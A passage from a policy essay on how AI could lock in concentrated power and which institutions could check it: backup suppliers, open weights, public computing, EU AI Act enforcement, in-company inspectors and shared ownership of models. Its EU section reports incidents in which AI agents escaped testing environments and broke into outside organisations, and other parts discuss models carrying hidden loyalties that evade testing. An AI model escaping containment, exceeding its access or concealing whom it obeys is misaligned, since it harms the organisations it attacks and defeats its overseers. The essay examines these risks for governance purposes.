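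Even if the threat of sabotage works, it mainly protects states that can carry it out. China and the United States might each be able to keep the other from getting an unbeatable lead, but Bulgaria couldn't deter either of them, and a balance between the two would leave each free to dominate countries that depend on it. The threat also wouldn't protect people from their own government, since no foreign power is likely to risk a war over a ruler's use of AI to watch his citizens.

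### Whether a lead could become permanent

A leader that wanted to stay ahead forever would have to stop its followers before they caught up. It could use superior hacking tools to wreck their systems, persuade its government to cut off their chip supply, or use early profits to buy the mines and power stations they need. If this worked, even a three-month lead would become permanent.

The leader would still have to avoid what has ended other regimes. Rulers die, heirs quarrel, guards change sides, and children stop believing what their parents believed. Lock-in means that nobody can realistically remove or correct those in power any more, so it would require solving all these problems.

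*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes some ways a regime might keep itself in power. It could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies, so their loyalty would never fade. Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy the text unchanged, but each generation has interpreted them differently. A stored model would apply the founders' interpretation as well as their words. Future technology might also let rulers shape what their subjects' children want. If one country became a world government, no foreign rival would be left to overthrow it or take in its refugees. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years if nothing from outside interfered.

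A stored model would become outdated, though. A guard trained on the world of 2030 might not recognise a weapon invented in 2060. The regime could train a new guard, but whoever trained it could change whose commands it followed. The old model could supervise the training, but it might fail to detect hidden behaviour in a more capable one. A world government could avoid the problem by banning new inventions, but it would then be badly prepared for a new disease or a natural disaster, and it would have to enforce the ban everywhere.

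Whom the model obeys also matters. If it obeys only the founder, nobody can give it orders after he dies, unless he left instructions that cover every later dispute. If it obeys whoever holds a certain office, ambitious people will compete for that office, as they always have. A group of founders would have to agree on instructions for later disputes before any of them trusted the others with the machines.

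Developers also can't yet make a model perfectly loyal to anyone. The Indian Express mentions several hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents. A ruler who locked in a model with a hidden fault would make the fault permanent.

The fact that no past regime has lasted forever is weak evidence against lock-in, because all of them depended on people who aged, disagreed and disobeyed. Nobody has observed a ruler who could do without such people, so nobody can say how long one would last. The argument for lock-in has a similar weakness, because it relies on loyal models, automated industries and changes to human desires, none of which exist.

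Some people might want a kind of lock-in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two rival states could build their automated armies to be incapable of breaking a treaty, which might prevent a war that neither wants. But such a treaty could stay in force after both states came to regret it. Rousseau's objection that people can't give away their children's liberty would also apply, unless later generations could change the terms.

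A provider can gain lasting power from a temporary lead if its customers come to depend on it. Suppose a company has the best model for six months, and during that time a country's tax office, hospitals and courts all come to rely on it. Rivals then offer models that are just as good, and four months later an open-weight model is available for free. The company has lost its lead, but the tax office still needs 18 months to switch.

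## Institutions that could check concentrated AI power

The tax office could escape its provider's domination in three ways, one for each of Lovett's conditions. It could make leaving easier, reduce the imbalance of power between them, or subject the provider's power to rules that somebody can enforce in time. Each has drawbacks, and a remedy that works against a company may do nothing against the company's home government.

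### Making it cheaper to leave

The simplest protection is a second supplier. Suppose every month without a working system costs the country $50 million in uncollected tax. If switching takes 18 months and the provider gives one month's notice, a cutoff costs 17 months' losses, or $850 million. But if the tax office always sent a tenth of its returns to another model, its staff and software would be nearly ready to switch. If switching then took two months, a cutoff would cost only $50 million, which is $800 million less. A second model costing $3 million a year would therefore be worth having if the chance of a cutoff were above about 0.4% a year. Two American suppliers would protect the office from a dispute with either company, but not from an order by the US government.

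Marciniak recommends that public bodies buy AI only if the contract includes documented interfaces, portable data and logs, access for independent auditors, and a credible exit plan. The right to take data away is of little use, however, if no other system can read the format. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers leave a cloud provider on two months' notice and bans switching fees from January 2027. This would reduce the tax office's bills but would hardly shorten the 18 months it needs to switch.

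Competition law works more slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024, and a year later ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms in advance, so regulators don't have to prove harm first. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the European Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under this law in July 2026, and in September Google stopped favouring its other services in search results.

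These cases opened markets to rivals, which helps customers only if they can switch to one. Marciniak therefore wants competition authorities to examine the whole AI supply chain when they review a merger or partnership, including who has reserved computing capacity and how hard it is for customers to switch. Akimitsu agrees that the authorities can influence partnerships between cloud companies and model developers, but not the more concentrated stages of the chain. Breaking up a developer might also leave companies too small to pay for a frontier model.

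Open-weight models are the surest way to avoid depending on an AI provider, because nobody can take back a model that a tax office, for example, has already copied. Nobody can take it back from criminals either, and a model that helps a bank find flaws in its own software can also help a thief find them. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best ones, any dangerous ability of a frontier model will be available to everyone about four months later. That may be long enough to fix a web browser, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment, and a software update cannot protect people from a new disease.

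Developers can reduce this danger for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, though they could use the information if somebody supplied it with a question. This approach is unlikely to work for hacking, because a model that can write software can also find its flaws. Publishing a model's parameters is therefore easier to defend for some abilities than for others, but publishing a general-purpose model releases all its abilities at once.

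The other objection is that more competitors make the race tighter. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none can overpower the rest, but points out that this would leave them less time to make their models safe. A developer three months ahead can spend two months on extra tests and still release first, which it couldn't do with a two-week lead. A lead only helps if the developer uses the extra time for safety work.

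This objection matters less for the tax office than for Cotra's problem. The office needs several models good enough to check tax returns, and these could all come from companies well behind the frontier. Only someone who fears that the leading company will overpower the government has a reason to want rivals right behind it, and that person has to weigh that danger against the one the objection raises.

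### Public computing power

Governments can also build their own computing capacity. Marciniak argues that this would help universities, regulators and small firms, which otherwise have to test the big companies' claims on machines those companies own. Cloud companies often give researchers free credits, but the credits may steer research towards topics that suit the companies' platforms.

Europe's most powerful public computer, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Oracle delivered more than twelve times as many chips to its customers in a single quarter. JUPITER cost about €500 million, roughly what Google invested every day in the summer of 2026. Britain opened a smaller machine, Isambard-AI, with about 5,400 chips in July 2025. India has bought capacity instead of building it, and by the end of 2025 its start-ups and researchers could rent about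 38,000 chips in private data centres for less than a dollar an hour each. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus on a public machine and published its parameters and training methods in September 2025.

None of these programmes has produced a frontier model, but they don't have to match Google to be useful. Regulators can use public machines to test open-weight models, and a ministry can run these models on them if its AI provider cuts off access. In 2025 the EU announced a larger plan for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. They would cost billions of euros and still depend on foreign chips.

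Full self-sufficiency would require copying the whole supply chain, which not even the United States or China has done. American chip designers need factories in Asia, and those factories need European machines. Replacing one import can also increase dependence. Akimitsu gives the example of graphite, which can be mined or made from petroleum coke. China's share of the battery-grade synthetic material is 91–94%, even higher than its share of mined graphite. Sometimes buyers can do without a material. Cobalt-free batteries went from about 10% of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025.

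The alternative to self-sufficiency is often called managed interdependence. A country accepts importing most of its AI, but makes sure that it can keep essential services running during a cutoff and that its suppliers need something from it. Marciniak similarly defines digital sovereignty as the practical ability to protect data, audit systems, change suppliers and negotiate acceptable terms. Managed interdependence is much cheaper than self-sufficiency, but it requires something to bargain with, and few countries have a company like ASML.

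Countries without one could bargain together. Suppose ten of them each provide 2% of a provider's revenue. The provider could afford to lose any one of them, but if they had agreed to leave together, cutting off one would cost it 20% of its revenue. Each country would then risk losing the service over the other nine countries' quarrels, and the provider might offer some of them a better deal to break the agreement.

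### Rights for the people an AI system affects

A taxpayer whose return has been flagged by a model needs protection from both the tax office and the provider, whichever company supplies the model. Marciniak sees the greatest danger to people's rights where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. He wants everyone seriously affected by such a decision to get understandable reasons, the relevant evidence, a person responsible for it, and a way to appeal. The institution using the system should answer for all of it, so that the tax office can't blame the model's developer and the developer can't blame the cloud company.

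Of these, only the appeal puts the decision under effective control. Tribunals cost money and take time, and most people don't appeal. Winning an appeal also wouldn't make the tax office less dependent on its provider. Marciniak reviews earlier research and doesn't measure how well such rights work. He also notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions and member states, so people can't simply use it to challenge a company's decision.

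European law will give people more of this protection, but later than planned. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for most high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. These rules will require some users of high-risk systems to assess how the systems could affect people's rights before using them.

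Workers have sometimes won protection without a law. American screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023. Because the studios still needed writers, they agreed not to use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay or credit, and not to make writers use AI.

### What the European Union can do to model makers

The EU also regulates the companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Its powers over these companies under the 2024 AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, carries out most of this regulation.

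| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission may do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Several rounds of requests |
| 92 | Test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code | None known |
| 93 | Require a company to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None known |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |

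The Commission sent its first requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and their training data.

It then turned to incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents had broken into three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office considered insufficient. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which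 had affected Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. When they don't, the power to demand information is of limited use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources on 4 December who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

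The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the models were being tested. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The exemption matters because a company trying to overpower a government would probably use a model it had never released. If the exemption covers such models, the Commission could inspect only the less dangerous ones.

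Enforcement needs staff as well as legal powers. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and is building secure environments where it can test models itself. The Commission may still move slowly. When it began enforcing its law on online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases within months but fined nobody in the first year.

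Christoph puts the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, at over €9 billion, which is only about a twentieth of what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026. A company can avoid a penalty by promising to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding, unlike the voluntary commitments AI companies usually make.

Experts given access to the tax office's model under these powers might discover that somebody had altered it to flag fewer returns from certain companies. But the office's greatest fear is losing the model, and the Commission can't make an American company keep supplying one, least of all against an order from Washington. It can only take a model off the European market. The more European hospitals and ministries rely on a model, the more a recall would hurt them, and the less likely a provider is to believe that the Commission would order one.

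### Inspectors inside the companies

Only someone inside a company can find out what its unreleased models can do and whose instructions they follow. METR could study Anthropic only with the company's permission, and the company cut evidence from the published report. Evaluators with standing access would have a right to enter at any time, see every model the company was running, talk to staff in private and report to a regulator without the company's approval. This access would create a security risk, because an evaluator who can copy a model's parameters can also leak or sell them.

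It also matters who pays the evaluators. An open letter summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. The White House accord also relies largely on the companies.

There is good evidence from another industry that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a mistake. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were sometimes checked by others. Under the old system, auditors had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was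 above it. The new auditors were much more truthful, and the factories they inspected began to pollute less. A model's loyalties are far harder to measure than pollution, but an auditor chosen and paid by an AI company would have the same conflict of interest.

Cotra proposes two rules for inspectors to enforce. The first is that a company must offer for sale any model it uses internally, which would keep it from secretly using a model far better than anyone else's. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the three models it had trained but not released, or stop using them. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the models running in a company's data centres with those it sells.

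The rule would reduce the imbalance of power but not remove it, because the company could still run far more copies than any customer. The company could also set a price that nobody would pay, unless the law limited prices too. The biggest drawback is that dangerous models would go on sale sooner. Under the rule, Anthropic could not have limited Mythos to selected organisations while also using it internally. Developers might wait to use a new model until it was safe to sell, which would slow their research, though people who worry about an AI race might welcome that.

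Cotra's other rule is that companies must train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. Such a model would refuse to help with a coup. This would limit the company's power where it is most dangerous, but it would also make the content of the law much more important, since a dictator could change it. In a democracy, lawyers often disagree about what the law requires, so somebody would have to decide what the model should do in the meantime. Foreign customers would also have reason to worry, because an American model that obeyed American law would obey an order like the one in June and stop working for a Swedish hospital.

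This rule is also much harder to verify, because a model might behave lawfully in every test and still obey a secret instruction that nobody thought to try. Inspectors would have to watch the training as well as the finished model, for example by checking records of the training data and requiring two people to approve every change. They would then know exactly how to change whom the model obeys.

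### Who controls the regulator

A government that enforced all these rules could inspect every model, take any of them off the market and decide whose instructions they follow. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch fears that nationalisation would give the executive branch this kind of detailed control. The state might then dominate people more thoroughly than any company could, because it also has the police and the army. But a weak state could not restrain AI companies. Nobody in Bengal could restrain the East India Company, and Parliament managed it only because it was stronger than the company. The problem is therefore how to make a state strong enough to control AI companies without letting any one person or faction use that strength freely.

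Separation of powers is the traditional check on concentrated power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to extend it to AI through overlapping authorities that check one another, and say that their proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. In the case of the June order, an official might have been able to suspend a model for three days, after which a judge would have had to approve. The government could still have reacted immediately to a real danger, but it would have had to show a court its evidence in the first week. Anthropic's customers instead waited 19 days for officials to change their minds. A legislature could also assign the inspection of models to an agency that neither buys them nor can ban them. By contrast, the European Commission investigates, judges and fines companies, though they can appeal to the EU's courts.

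Court review would cause delays, and judges who know little about AI might believe whatever officials told them. A court's ruling also has force only if soldiers and police accept it. If the army's AI systems took orders from the president alone, a judge could declare an order illegal and the systems would still carry it out. The division of powers would therefore have to be built into the systems, for example by making them require approval from two independent authorities before acting against citizens. Even this would protect only the country's own people, because foreign people and institutions have no vote and may have no standing in court.

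International control would give other countries a say. In November 2026, the open letter's signatories also urged the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI. If it resembles the Financial Stability Board, as the name suggests, it would coordinate national regulators but could not compel anyone. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU was meanwhile renewing its efforts to reach a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres.

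International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can detect that a country is diverting nuclear material, but they depend on governments to respond. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agency that owned the most advanced AI models could do much more than inspect, but if a faction took control of it, no rival power would be left to resist. An international inspectorate for AI would therefore be much safer than an international monopoly, but also weaker.

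Under plural ownership, several countries or customers would own a model together, and each would hold one of the keys used to change it. If any three of five owners can act together, abuse requires three corrupt owners. If all five must agree, any one of them can block abuse, but can also block an urgent repair. The owners could set different thresholds for different decisions, such as four votes to cut off a customer but only two to pause a model that is behaving dangerously.

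The owners' votes protect them from one another, but not necessarily from governments. SWIFT belongs to its member banks around the world, and it still disconnected Iranian banks under government pressure. To avoid this, the owners of a shared model would need data centres in several countries, each able to run the model alone. They would have to pay for spare capacity, and every extra copy would give spies another place to steal it from.
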